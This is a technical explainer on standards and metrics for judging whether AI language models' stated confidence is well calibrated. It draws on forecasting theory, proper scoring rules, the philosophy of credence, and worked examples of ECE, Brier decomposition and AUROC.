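# Standards for judging whether an AI system's stated confidence is well calibrated

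## Stated confidence and the three standards for judging it

Stated confidence is the probability an AI system expresses that a claim, or its own answer, is correct. It can be a number ("90%") or a phrase ("almost certainly"). Most of these systems are large language models, which generate text and which people use to answer questions, write code and carry out longer tasks. Readers who cannot check an answer rely on its stated confidence, as does software that acts on a model's output without human review.

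Suppose a system gives 90% for a claim that proves false. A critic who faults the number because the claim was false is applying an outcome-based standard. A defender who replies that the information available at the time made the claim 90% likely is applying an evidence-relative standard. Someone who asks whether stating 90% was, beforehand, the choice with the best expected results is applying a prospective standard. Machine-learning researchers do not use these labels as a set. Their usual tests are outcome-based. The other two ideas come mainly from philosophy, and applying them to AI requires some argument.

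### How researchers read a model's confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $T$ is the number of tokens. Long answers get small products regardless of quality, so researchers often take the $T$-th root. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 scores 0.68 as a product and 0.88 after this correction. Both scores depend on the wording. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" make the same claim, but a model divides its probability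 between the two wordings. A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score.

Repeated sampling gives another signal of confidence. Models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers, and the share that agree in meaning serves as a confidence score. This score measures how stable an answer is, and a model that has absorbed a common misconception will repeat it quite consistently. In a small test on 100 trivia questions, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that for four of one model's nine errors, all three extra samples gave the same wrong answer.

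A model can also write its confidence as a number or a hedge. It generates this like any other text, and nothing in that process forces the number to match its token probabilities or the agreement among its samples. This written confidence still matters most in use because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) observe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, users and downstream software see only the generated text. They ask evaluators to specify which signal they are testing.

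A model's stated confidence can be nearly unrelated to other signals of its confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence, sampling agreement and a probe (a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations) in five small Qwen2.5 models, on factual and mathematical questions. Stated confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.086 with the other two signals. The probe and sampling agreement matched moderately well, but some match was to be expected because the researchers had trained the probe to predict whether samples would disagree.

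Stated confidence also varied with the form of the question. The models gave a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses when asked for a figure from 0 to 100. The researchers then let the same models choose between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. Answering gains points on average whenever the chance of being right exceeds two-thirds, so a model that is 90% confident should answer. The models passed in 26.8% of the cases where they had stated 90 or more.

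Token probabilities have a similar weakness. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The mean token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether token scores or stated figures were better calibrated. Much of this evidence comes from small open models, and the size of the gaps may well differ in the largest commercial systems. However, Kim and Kang saw the same dependence on context in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Some difference between the signals is to be expected, since the likelihood of a wording, the stability of an answer and a written self-assessment are different quantities.

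### Calibration

A system is calibrated if, among the claims to which it gives probability $p$, a fraction $p$ are true. In symbols, with $c$ for the confidence and $Y = 1$ when the claim is true:

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

If a system is well calibrated, about ninety of every hundred claims it states with 90% confidence are true, as are about sixty of every hundred it states with 60% confidence. This definition doesn't apply to a single claim, which is either true or false, so the fraction true can only be 0 or 1. One false claim at 90% also doesn't show that a system is miscalibrated, because a calibrated system must be wrong on about a tenth of the claims it rates at 90%.

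Whether a system counts as well calibrated also depends on which claims are grouped together. Suppose a system states 90% confidence in each of fifty medical claims, of which forty are true, and each of fifty historical claims, all of which are true. It is perfectly calibrated over the hundred claims, but overconfident about medicine and underconfident about history.

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help identify its wrong answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that always gives 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. To be useful, a forecaster also needs resolution, meaning that its probabilities separate true claims from false ones. In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, stated confidence did better than sampling agreement on expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, but had only half the resolution.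 It did worse on the Brier score, the mean squared difference between probability and outcome, which reflects both calibration and resolution.

### Uncertainty in the world and uncertainty from missing knowledge

Someone might give 50% for heads because a fair coin is about to be tossed, or 50% that a treaty came before a war because she cannot remember the order. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric. It comes from the world or the task, and further study will not remove it. They usually also count ambiguity in a question as aleatoric, such as when several answers are valid. The second kind, epistemic uncertainty, comes from missing knowledge that the speaker could in principle acquire.

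Statisticians make the division exact by imagining many models, all of them compatible with the training data:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x, \theta))\big] + I(y; \theta \mid x)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for one of these models and $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ for the average over all of them. $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each model, and the last term measures how much the models disagree. If every model gives 50%, all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half of them give 100% and the other half 0%, all the uncertainty is epistemic, but the average is still 50%, so that number alone does not distinguish the two cases.

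The formula is awkward to apply to a language model. A company deploys a single trained model, so there is no disagreement between models to measure, and the last term falls to zero. Lin and colleagues note that the calculation then counts ignorance as irreducible chance. They also find the boundary between the two blurry for systems that use tools, since a system can sometimes remove noise in an observation by repeating a search or checking another source.

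The distinction shows how much better a speaker's stated confidence could have been. Nobody has grounds for a better figure than 50% before the coin toss. The date of the treaty is already fixed, so a better-informed speaker could have given a figure near 0 or 100%. Many of the factual questions in AI tests are like the one about the treaty, and a probability for such a question describes the speaker's information, because nothing about the fact itself is left to chance.

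### One false claim at 90%

Suppose a user asks a system when a town's bridge opened. The system searches and finds a newspaper article, a guidebook and the council's website, all of which give 1932. It answers "1932" and states 90% confidence. The bridge actually opened in 1931. The guidebook had misprinted the date, the other two sources had copied it, and nothing in any of them revealed the mistake. Suppose also that evidence of this kind justifies about 90% confidence.

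By the outcome-based standard, a probability is better the closer it is to what turned out to be true. The system's 90% confidence in its claim about the bridge was therefore poor, because the claim was false. Its squared error is 0.81, against 0.01 for a statement of 10% and 0 for a statement of 0%. One reason to use this standard is that users want the truth, which other people can check. The system's record can still be good by the same standard if nine in ten of its claims at 90% are true, since such a record includes some false claims like the one about the bridge.

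The statement fully meets the evidence-relative standard, which counts a probability as good if the speaker's evidence supported it at the time. Philosophers call that degree of support evidential probability. For a language model, the evidence would include what it retained from training, the text in its prompt and the results of its tools. The later discovery of the misprint does not change what the three sources supported when the system answered. A system that stated 10% on the same sources would have been closer to the truth by luck. The standard is hard to apply in practice because an evaluator can look up when a bridge opened but not how strongly three documents support a date.

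The prospective standard also depends on what the user will do. Suppose he will engrave a plaque at once if the stated figure is 90% or higher, and will telephone the county archive first if it is lower. A wrong plaque costs £2,000 and the call costs £20. The evidence supports 90%, but stating that figure leads to a 10% chance of a wrong plaque, an expected loss of £200. Stating 80% leads to the £20 call, so it has better prospects, and this would be so even if the bridge had opened in 1932. The conflict disappears if the user would telephone even at 90%. The standard can also apply to a general method of stating confidence, and a method of adjusting figures for careless users may have poor prospects once users learn to discount them. The term follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who holds that people ought to do what is best in prospect, given their evidence.

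### Faithfulness

A system's stated confidence is faithful if it matches the system's internal confidence, whether or not either is justified. Faithfulness is independent of all three standards. If the system in the bridge case stated 90% but had an internal confidence of 60%, its statement fitted the evidence but was unfaithful. If another system misread the sources, became 90% confident that the answer was 1923 and stated 90%, its statement was faithful but had no support.

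Good calibration does not establish faithfulness either. Lin and colleagues warn that stated confidence may be calibrated over many answers without representing the model's internal state for a particular answer.

A more basic difficulty is that a model may have no internal confidence for its stated confidence to match. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, find it plausible that models have credences, the philosophers' word for degrees of confidence, but consider the evidence inconclusive. Even if models do have credences, they argue, the experimental techniques for measuring them may not do so accurately. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria that an internal representation must meet to count usefully as a belief, and allows that language models may contain nothing that meets them. Experiments on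 faithfulness therefore compare stated confidence with a stand-in, such as token probability or sampling agreement. A low correlation like the 0.086 above could mean either that models misreport their confidence or that the stand-ins measure something else.

### Murphy's three kinds of goodness in a weather forecast

Weather forecasters faced a version of this problem before language models existed. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguished three things that people mean by "good". Consistency is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgment. Quality is the match between forecasts and the weather that followed. Value is the economic or other benefit that decision-makers gain from using the forecasts.

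Quality and value often differ. A verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is high in quality but nearly worthless. Another example is a model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots. Its forecast would score poorly on most standard measures, though it could be very useful to the person writing the public forecast. According to the guide, deliberate overforecasting may be justified when missing an event has serious consequences, as with fog at an airport. A forecaster who does this gives up some consistency to gain value, much as a system would if it told the owner of the plaque 80%.

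Murphy's quality corresponds closely to the outcome-based standard, and his consistency corresponds to faithfulness. Consistency raises the same problem of access, even when the forecasters are human. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, studied 590 temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City but could not assess consistency because they had no access to the forecasters' judgments. They called consistency the only type of goodness completely under the forecaster's control, and said it is difficult for others to verify.

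Value matches the prospective standard less closely. Both concern results, but value in Murphy's sense depends on the benefits users actually get, whereas the prospective standard depends on the benefits that could be expected beforehand. Suppose a city evacuates because of a well-founded storm warning, and the storm then turns away. The warning may have negative value in Murphy's sense and still have been the best statement to make.

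The evidence-relative standard has no counterpart in Murphy's scheme. CAWCR's definition of consistency comes closest, since it refers to the forecaster's best judgement "based upon his/her knowledge base". But this phrase only describes where the judgement comes from. A forecaster who misreads the charts and honestly reports the result is fully consistent, even if the charts did not support the forecast.

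## The outcome-based standard: judging confidence by what turned out to be true

By 1950, meteorologists had been arguing for more than half a century about how to check weather forecasts. Brier (1950) wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that one of the main obstacles was that they could not agree on a scale of goodness. The score now named after him uses only the stated probability of each forecast and whether the event happened. Researchers apply it to language models in the same way, using test questions instead of weather events.

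### The case for judging by outcomes

Because outcomes are public, two people who disagree about everything else can compute the same score from the same list of statements and results. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes an example from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of pundits. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a probability of 65%, and 15% of them came about. Pessimists gave bleak scenarios a probability of 70%, and 12% came about. Some of the pessimists expected Canada to break up. Tetlock could score them without deciding what a reasonable person would have thought about Canada at the time, and a pundit's record was the same even if he still believed his reasons had been good.

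The standard also works without a "true" probability. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considers the suggestion that the true chance of rain on a given day is the share of wet days among days that looked identical to it in every relevant respect. He doubts that anyone could pick out such days in practice, or that two forecasters would pick the same ones. To check calibration, one only has to collect the days on which the forecaster said 30% and see how often it rained. This is a bigger advantage for a model's answers about bridges and treaties, where the facts are already fixed.

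People who rely on a claim also gain or lose depending on whether it is true. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) consider decision-makers who take each forecast at face value and do whatever would be best if it were right. Their regret is the average extra loss compared with acting on how often the event actually happened when each forecast was given. Foster and Hart prove that this regret equals the forecaster's calibration error, when the error is computed from the decision-maker's own losses. Calibrated forecasts therefore leave no regret of this kind for any decision-maker whose losses are bounded.

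In the bridge example, a wrong plaque costs £2,000 and a call to the archive costs £20. A user who minimises his expected costs will skip the call only if the stated confidence is above 99%. Suppose a system states 99.5% confidence in claims of which only 95% are true. He skips the call and loses £100 per plaque on average, whereas calling every time would have cost £20. His regret is £80 per plaque, all of it due to the system's miscalibration.

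### What forecasters must expect of their own records

Dawid also proved a theorem that makes it hard for a forecaster to object to the test. Call a forecaster coherent if his probabilities obey the laws of probability. Suppose he forecasts one day at a time and learns each result before he makes the next forecast. A tester picks out some of the days, by any rule that uses only information available before the outcome. Let $p_k$ be the share of the picked days, up to day $k$, on which the event happened, and let $\pi_k$ be the average probability he gave on those days. If the picking goes on forever, a coherent forecaster must assign probability 1 to

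$$p_k - \pi_k \to 0$$

The tester could pick the days on which the forecaster said about 30%, so the forecaster must be certain that he will turn out to be calibrated. The tester could also pick Mondays, or days that follow rain.

Dawid thought this was a problem for coherence. Suppose the temperature has exceeded a forecaster's median (the value he thought it had an even chance of exceeding) on 80% of a long run of days. By his own probabilities, this was almost impossible. Yet correcting his next forecast for the bias would be incoherent, because he already took the whole record into account when making it. Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities the way doctors treat a statistical program for diagnosis, which they use tentatively and change or discard once its predictions clearly conflict with what happens to patients. People can already treat a language model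 this way, because nobody has to regard it as infallible.

In a comment printed with the article, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but not this reading of it. He thought it reasonable to believe that one will eventually learn everything there is to learn about tomorrow's rain. He also stressed how little coherence requires. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. On either view, establishing that a system's probabilities fit the world requires checking them against outcomes, not just against one another.

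### Accuracy as the aim of belief

Some philosophers hold that only accuracy ultimately makes one degree of confidence, or credence, better than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) sets out the best-known argument of this kind, which James M. Joyce published in 1998. Joyce assumes that a credence is better the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, and the closer it is to 0 if the claim is false. He then lays down conditions for a measure of inaccuracy, all of which the Brier score meets, and adds a rule from decision theory that one should never choose an option if another would be better however the world turned out. From these he proves that credences that break the laws of probability also break this rule.

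For example, suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 that a coin will land heads and 0.6 that it will land tails. If it lands heads, the squared errors add up to $0.3^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.45$, and if it lands tails, they add up to 0.65. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would have given totals of 0.405 and 0.605. These credences are more accurate either way, and the person could have worked this out before the toss.

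Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, start from a similar norm, "Approximate the truth", and derive from it not only the laws of probability but also the usual rule for learning. Under this rule, someone who learns $E$ changes her credence in $A$ to her old credence in $A$ and $E$ together, divided by her old credence in $E$. Nobody can minimise inaccuracy directly without already knowing the truth, so under the norm people should minimise the inaccuracy they expect, judged by their current credences. An accuracy-first philosopher can therefore say that the system's 90% confidence about the bridge was inaccurate but still reasonable, because accuracy depends on the outcome, while reasonableness depends on what the system could expect beforehand.

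Joyce's argument depends on accuracy being the only fundamental good. Otherwise the more accurate credences might be worse in some other respect, such as how well they match the evidence, and it could then be rational to keep the less accurate ones. The encyclopedia entry suggests that defenders try to show that each supposed extra virtue is valuable only because it tends to make credences accurate.

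Accuracy also differs from calibration, although both depend on outcomes. Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times, and it lands heads on the first toss and tails on all the others. A credence of 0.001 in heads on the first toss matches the frequency of heads exactly, so it is perfectly calibrated, but a credence of 0.9 would have been far closer to the truth. Joyce counts this against calibration as an aim of belief. Defenders of calibration answer that he is begging the question, since they think credences should match frequencies rather than get close to the truth. A user betting on the first toss has good reason to side with Joyce, because the more accurate credence would be more useful for that bet.

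### Why the Brier score rewards candour

A badly chosen score gives forecasters a reason to misreport their confidence. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, so that a forecast of 70% is penalized 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false. A forecaster that believes the claim is 70% likely has an expected penalty of $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$ if it reports 70%, but only 0.30 if it reports 100%. Under this rule, a forecaster minimizes its expected penalty by reporting 100% for every claim it considers more likely true than false.

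Squaring the distance removes the incentive. Let $p$ be the probability the forecaster holds and $q$ the probability it states. The claim is true with probability $p$, in which case the squared error is $(1-q)^2$, and otherwise the squared error is $q^2$. The expected Brier score is therefore

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The forecaster cannot change $p(1-p)$. The other term is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when the forecaster states what it believes. If it believes 70%, its expected score is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 90% and 0.30 for stating 100%. Statisticians call a score proper if a forecaster's expected score from stating its true belief is always at least as good as from stating anything else, and strictly proper if it is always better.

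The algebra doesn't depend on where $p$ comes from. If $p$ is the forecaster's belief, the forecaster expects its best score from reporting that belief honestly. This is true even of a forecaster with terrible judgment, although its actual score will be bad. If $p$ is the actual frequency of truth among claims of a certain kind, the best number to state for all of them is that frequency. The argument for candour also assumes that the forecaster is trying to score well. A language model has nothing to gain from a good Brier score unless its developers train it on one, and if they do, a proper score at least avoids rewarding exaggeration.

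### The logarithmic score

The Brier score is only one of many proper scores. Another common choice charges $-\ln q$ when the claim is true and $-\ln(1-q)$ when it is false. Stating $q$ instead of $p$ raises the expected logarithmic score by

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This is never negative, and it is zero only when $q = p$, so the logarithmic score is strictly proper too. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident errors:

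| Confidence stated in a false claim | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

Raising the stated confidence in a false claim from 99% to 100% barely changes the Brier score, but it makes the logarithmic penalty infinite, which no number of later successes can offset.

The Brier score and the logarithmic score can rank systems differently. Suppose two systems answer the same hundred questions and each gets 99 right. The first states 100% confidence every time and the second states 90%. Lower is better on both scores. The first system has the better Brier score, 0.010 against 0.018, but its single error makes its logarithmic score infinite, while the second system's is about 0.13.

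Leitgeb and Pettigrew argue that only quadratic measures like Brier's are legitimate, because they find that any other measure leads people who follow their norms into dilemmas. A more practical way to choose a score is to consider how users will act on the probabilities. Any proper score is equivalent to a weighted average of losses over simple yes-or-no decisions, each of which depends on whether the probability is above some threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score puts much more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, which suits cases like the plaque, where the user acts differently at 98% and at 99.5%. However, its losses are unbounded, so one mistake can outweigh everything else in the record. Foster and Hart also have to exclude it from their theorem, which assumes bounded losses.

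### What a single outcome can show

A single outcome cannot refute a probability strictly between 0 and 1, since even a well-calibrated system gets some claims wrong. The false claim about the bridge therefore does not prove that the system was overconfident.

The Brier score on a single claim is a poor guide even to which of two systems is better. Suppose that 90% of claims of a certain kind are true, and that one system states 90% confidence in each of them while another states 100%. The calibrated system has the better expected score, 0.09 against 0.10. But on any one claim the overconfident system has a 90% chance of scoring better, because when the claim is true it scores 0 and the calibrated system scores 0.01.

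The advantage of honesty shows up over many claims. The overconfident system stays ahead only if fewer than one claim in twenty is false, and the chance of this after a hundred independent claims is about 2%. If a system is calibrated at 90%, the chance that 70 or fewer of a hundred independent claims prove true is less than one in ten million, so an evaluator who sees such a record can safely conclude that the system is not calibrated at that level.

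Strictly speaking, even this record cannot prove that a forecaster is miscalibrated, because, as Kadane pointed out, no finite run of results constrains a long-run limit. Kadane asked what finite sequence should persuade a forecaster that he is miscalibrated. Dawid's answer was to choose in advance a pattern of failure that would be very improbable if the forecasts were right, and to start doubting the forecasts if it occurs, roughly as statisticians do when they test a hypothesis. He admitted that he could see no clear logical principles for applying this in detail.

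The odds above assume that the answers are independent. Dawid discusses an argument by J. M. Harrison that a person's estimates of seemingly unrelated quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, are related because the same person makes them. Someone unsure of his own calibration would learn something about one estimate from an error in another. A language model's errors may well be linked in this way, for instance if it learned several answers from the same unreliable website. A hundred answers would then carry less information than a hundred independent ones, and the odds would be too extreme.

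So the outcome-based standard can assess a long record with some confidence, but it can hardly assess a single statement. The score of 0.81 for the bridge means only that the stated 90% was far from the truth. Someone using this standard can't infer from the score that the system should have stated a different number.

### Calibration without knowledge

A different objection survives even with unlimited data. Dawid had wondered whether some coherent set of probabilities could guarantee its own calibration, whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, settled the matter in a one-page note by imagining an adversary who controls the weather. The adversary works out each day's forecast $x$ and sets the chance of rain to $f(x)$, where

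$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x + \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if } x \le \tfrac{1}{2} \\ 1 - x & \text{if } x > \tfrac{1}{2} \end{cases}$$

If the forecast is 30%, the chance of rain is 80%, and if the forecast is 70%, the chance is 30%. The chance of rain never equals the forecast, so on the days with forecast $x$ the frequency of rain approaches something other than $x$. The adversary can do this to any fixed forecasting rule, because it can run the rule itself to find out what the forecast will be.

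Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who may randomise can bring stated probabilities and actual frequencies arbitrarily close together, whatever the sequence of events. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe the adversary in this line of work as seeing everything the forecaster does except the result of the randomisation.

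To see why this helps, suppose the forecaster privately tosses a coin and announces 45% if it lands heads and 55% if it lands tails. The adversary may know this plan but must set the chance of rain before the coin lands, so it cannot make rain more likely after one number than after the other. If it sets the chance at 50%, each forecast is off by five percentage points, and the forecaster can shrink the error by choosing closer numbers. If it sets the chance higher, the record will show rain on more than half the days, and the forecaster raises both numbers.

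In their 2011 paper, Foster and Vohra give a short proof that a plan of this sort always exists. They treat forecasting as a game in which the forecaster's loss is its calibration error, and it may state only the probabilities $0, 1/k, 2/k, \dots, 1$. If the adversary had to reveal its strategy in advance, though not the results of its dice rolls, the forecaster could calculate the chance of rain each day, given everything so far, and state the nearest permitted figure. Over a long enough run, this would keep the expected calibration error to at most $1/k$. By the minimax theorem, in a finite game where one side's loss is the other's gain, it makes no difference which side has to reveal its randomised strategy first. The forecaster must therefore have a randomised strategy that guarantees the same small expected error whatever the weather.

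With this strategy, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can get as good a calibration score as one who knows the exact law that governs it. A good calibration score is therefore weak evidence of expertise.

The construction needs feedback after every forecast. A language model answering a fixed list of questions gets no feedback, and usually nobody has designed the questions to exploit its answers. But in that setting, a model that can't tell which of its answers are right has an easier way to appear well calibrated. It can state its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, like the model described earlier that always gives 0.7.

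### Two replies: proper scores and subgroups

One reply is to test experts by the Brier score instead of by calibration alone, as Foster and Hart (2022) recommend in *Calibeating*. In their example, wet and dry days alternate. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain before each wet day and 0% before each dry day, while another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated in the long run, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

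A forecaster cannot bring the Brier score down to zero by randomising. If rain each day is as random as an independent toss of a fair coin, no forecasting method can get a long-run score below 0.25. If there is a pattern, only forecasters who find it can do better. Suppose rain usually comes in spells of exactly two days, so the day after the first wet day of a spell has a 90% chance of rain. A forecaster who notices this can average 0.09 on those days.

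Foster and Hart also show that experts can become calibrated without giving up their knowledge. Suppose it has rained on 40% of the days when a forecaster said 70%. Anyone can improve on his forecasts by replacing each probability he gives with the frequency of rain so far on days when he gave it, so that 70% currently becomes 40%. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the size of his calibration error. It works because he grouped the days usefully, and the method keeps his groups while correcting their probabilities.

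A Brier score of 0.25 may come from an ignorant forecaster or from an unpredictable event, so comparisons are only fair between systems that face the same questions. The choice of score can also affect how forecasters compare. Foster and Hart (2026) construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of which does at least as well as the other by the Brier score but worse by another proper score. Calibration itself does not have this problem, since they also prove that as ordinary calibration error goes to zero, so does calibration error measured by any bounded proper score.

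The other reply keeps calibration as the test and makes it harder to pass. In the 2011 paper, Foster and Vohra describe weather that repeats two dry days and two wet days forever. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated over all days, over odd-numbered days and over even-numbered days. But it always rains after two dry days in a row, so a tester who looks only at the days that follow two dry days will find him miscalibrated.

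Machine-learning researchers call a requirement of this kind multicalibration. The tester fixes a collection $\mathcal{G}$ of groups of questions, which may overlap, and requires that for every group $G$ in it and every stated confidence $p$,

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p,\; x \in G) = p$$

at least approximately, where $x$ is the question. The system described earlier that was overconfident about medicine and underconfident about history fails this test if the two subjects are among the groups. To pass, it would have to state different confidence for each of them, which requires knowing something about how reliable it is in both. The groups must depend on features that someone could identify before knowing the answer. Dawid's theorem carries the same restriction, because a tester who could choose days by their outcomes could pick only the dry ones and make any forecaster look bad.

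The main practical difficulty is getting enough data. If a tester sorts 1,000 questions into fifty topics and ten levels of confidence, each combination has an average of only two answers. Testers therefore have to choose a limited number of groups, and a system can be badly miscalibrated on a group they didn't check.

In theory, a forecaster who receives feedback can also pass a wide range of tests without knowing anything about the events. Foster and Vohra report a result by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that some randomised method will eventually pass every check a computer could carry out on the record, whatever the sequence of events. Sandroni also proved that if a test reaches a verdict after a finite time and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, someone with no knowledge can pass it with high probability too. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because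 he can treat it as a random choice among known tests. Foster and Vohra explain this weakness by noting that calibration guarantees only that, at some distant date, the forecasts will agree with what has already happened, not with what happens afterwards.

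## Calibration metrics and what each assumes

Suppose a system answers 100 test questions and states its confidence in each answer. It gives 90% for 60 answers, of which 48 are right, and 60% for the other 40, of which 26 are right. Its accuracy is therefore 80% in the first group, 65% in the second and 74% overall. The usual metrics can all be computed from a record like this because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, they need only a confidence score for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is correct. The metrics can still give quite different impressions of the same answers.

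### The reliability diagram and the average gap

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against stated confidence. The points of a perfectly calibrated system lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. For example, a system that is 80% accurate when it states 90% confidence and 65% accurate when it states 60% confidence is overconfident at 90% and slightly underconfident at 60%. If the confidences take many different values, the evaluator first sorts the answers into bins, such as 80 to 90%, and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence.

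Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert a_m - c_m \rvert$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $N$ is the number of answers, and $n_m$, $a_m$ and $c_m$ are the number of answers, the accuracy and the average confidence in bin $m$. In the example, the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$.

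Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them and takes the square root at the end:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,(a_m - c_m)^2}$$

This gives $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.4 \times 0.0025} = \sqrt{0.007}$, or about 0.084. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) treats both metrics as members of a family that raises the gaps to some power $q$, and notes that the error never falls as $q$ rises. RMS error is therefore never below ECE. The two differ widely when a few gaps are very large. A system that is off by 8 percentage points everywhere scores 0.08 on both. A system that is perfectly calibrated on 90 of 100 answers and off by 80 points on the other ten also has an ECE of 0.08, but its RMS error is 0.25.

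### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score needs no bins:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total for the hundred answers is 19.4, so the score is 0.194.

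In 1973 Murphy split this score into three parts, which Lin and colleagues describe as a reliability term, a resolution term and a base-rate term. To see where they come from, take a group of answers that all have confidence $c_m$ and of which a share $a_m$ are right. Their average squared error is $(c_m - a_m)^2 + a_m(1 - a_m)$, which is 0.17 for the 90% group and 0.23 for the 60% group. The second piece is the variance of the outcomes within the group. The average variance within groups equals the overall variance minus the variance between groups, so with $\bar{a}$ for the overall accuracy,

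$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}(c_m - a_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}(a_m - \bar{a})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is the square of the RMS error, 0.007, and lower is better. Resolution is $0.6 \times 0.06^2 + 0.4 \times 0.09^2 = 0.0054$, and higher is better. Uncertainty is $0.74 \times 0.26 = 0.1924$. Together they give $0.007 - 0.0054 + 0.1924 = 0.194$. The formula is exact only when all the answers in a bin have the same confidence. Otherwise, it needs extra terms.

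The uncertainty term makes up nearly all of the score in the example. Weather forecasters who cover the same days share this term, so it cancels when their scores are compared. Language models don't share it even when they answer the same questions, because each model rates its own answers and the term depends on how many of those are right. A model that gets 95% of the questions right and always states 95% confidence has a Brier score of 0.0475, far better than 0.194, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. A difference in Brier score between two models may therefore mostly reflect accuracy, which evaluators can check by publishing the three terms separately.

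### AUROC

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

The example contains $74 \times 26 = 1{,}924$ pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 672 pairs, the wrong answer does in 312, and 940 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is $(672 + 470)/1{,}924$, or about 0.594, so the system's confidence is only a weak guide to which answers are wrong.

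AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If the system had stated 2% instead of 90% and 1% instead of 60%, its AUROC would still be 0.594, but its ECE would be 0.724. A variant that states the overall accuracy for every answer has the reverse problem, with an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of only 0.5. The next table compares the system with this variant and with one that states each group's actual accuracy.

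| Metric | States 90% and 60% | Always states 74% | States 80% and 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| RMS error (lower is better) | 0.084 | 0 | 0 |
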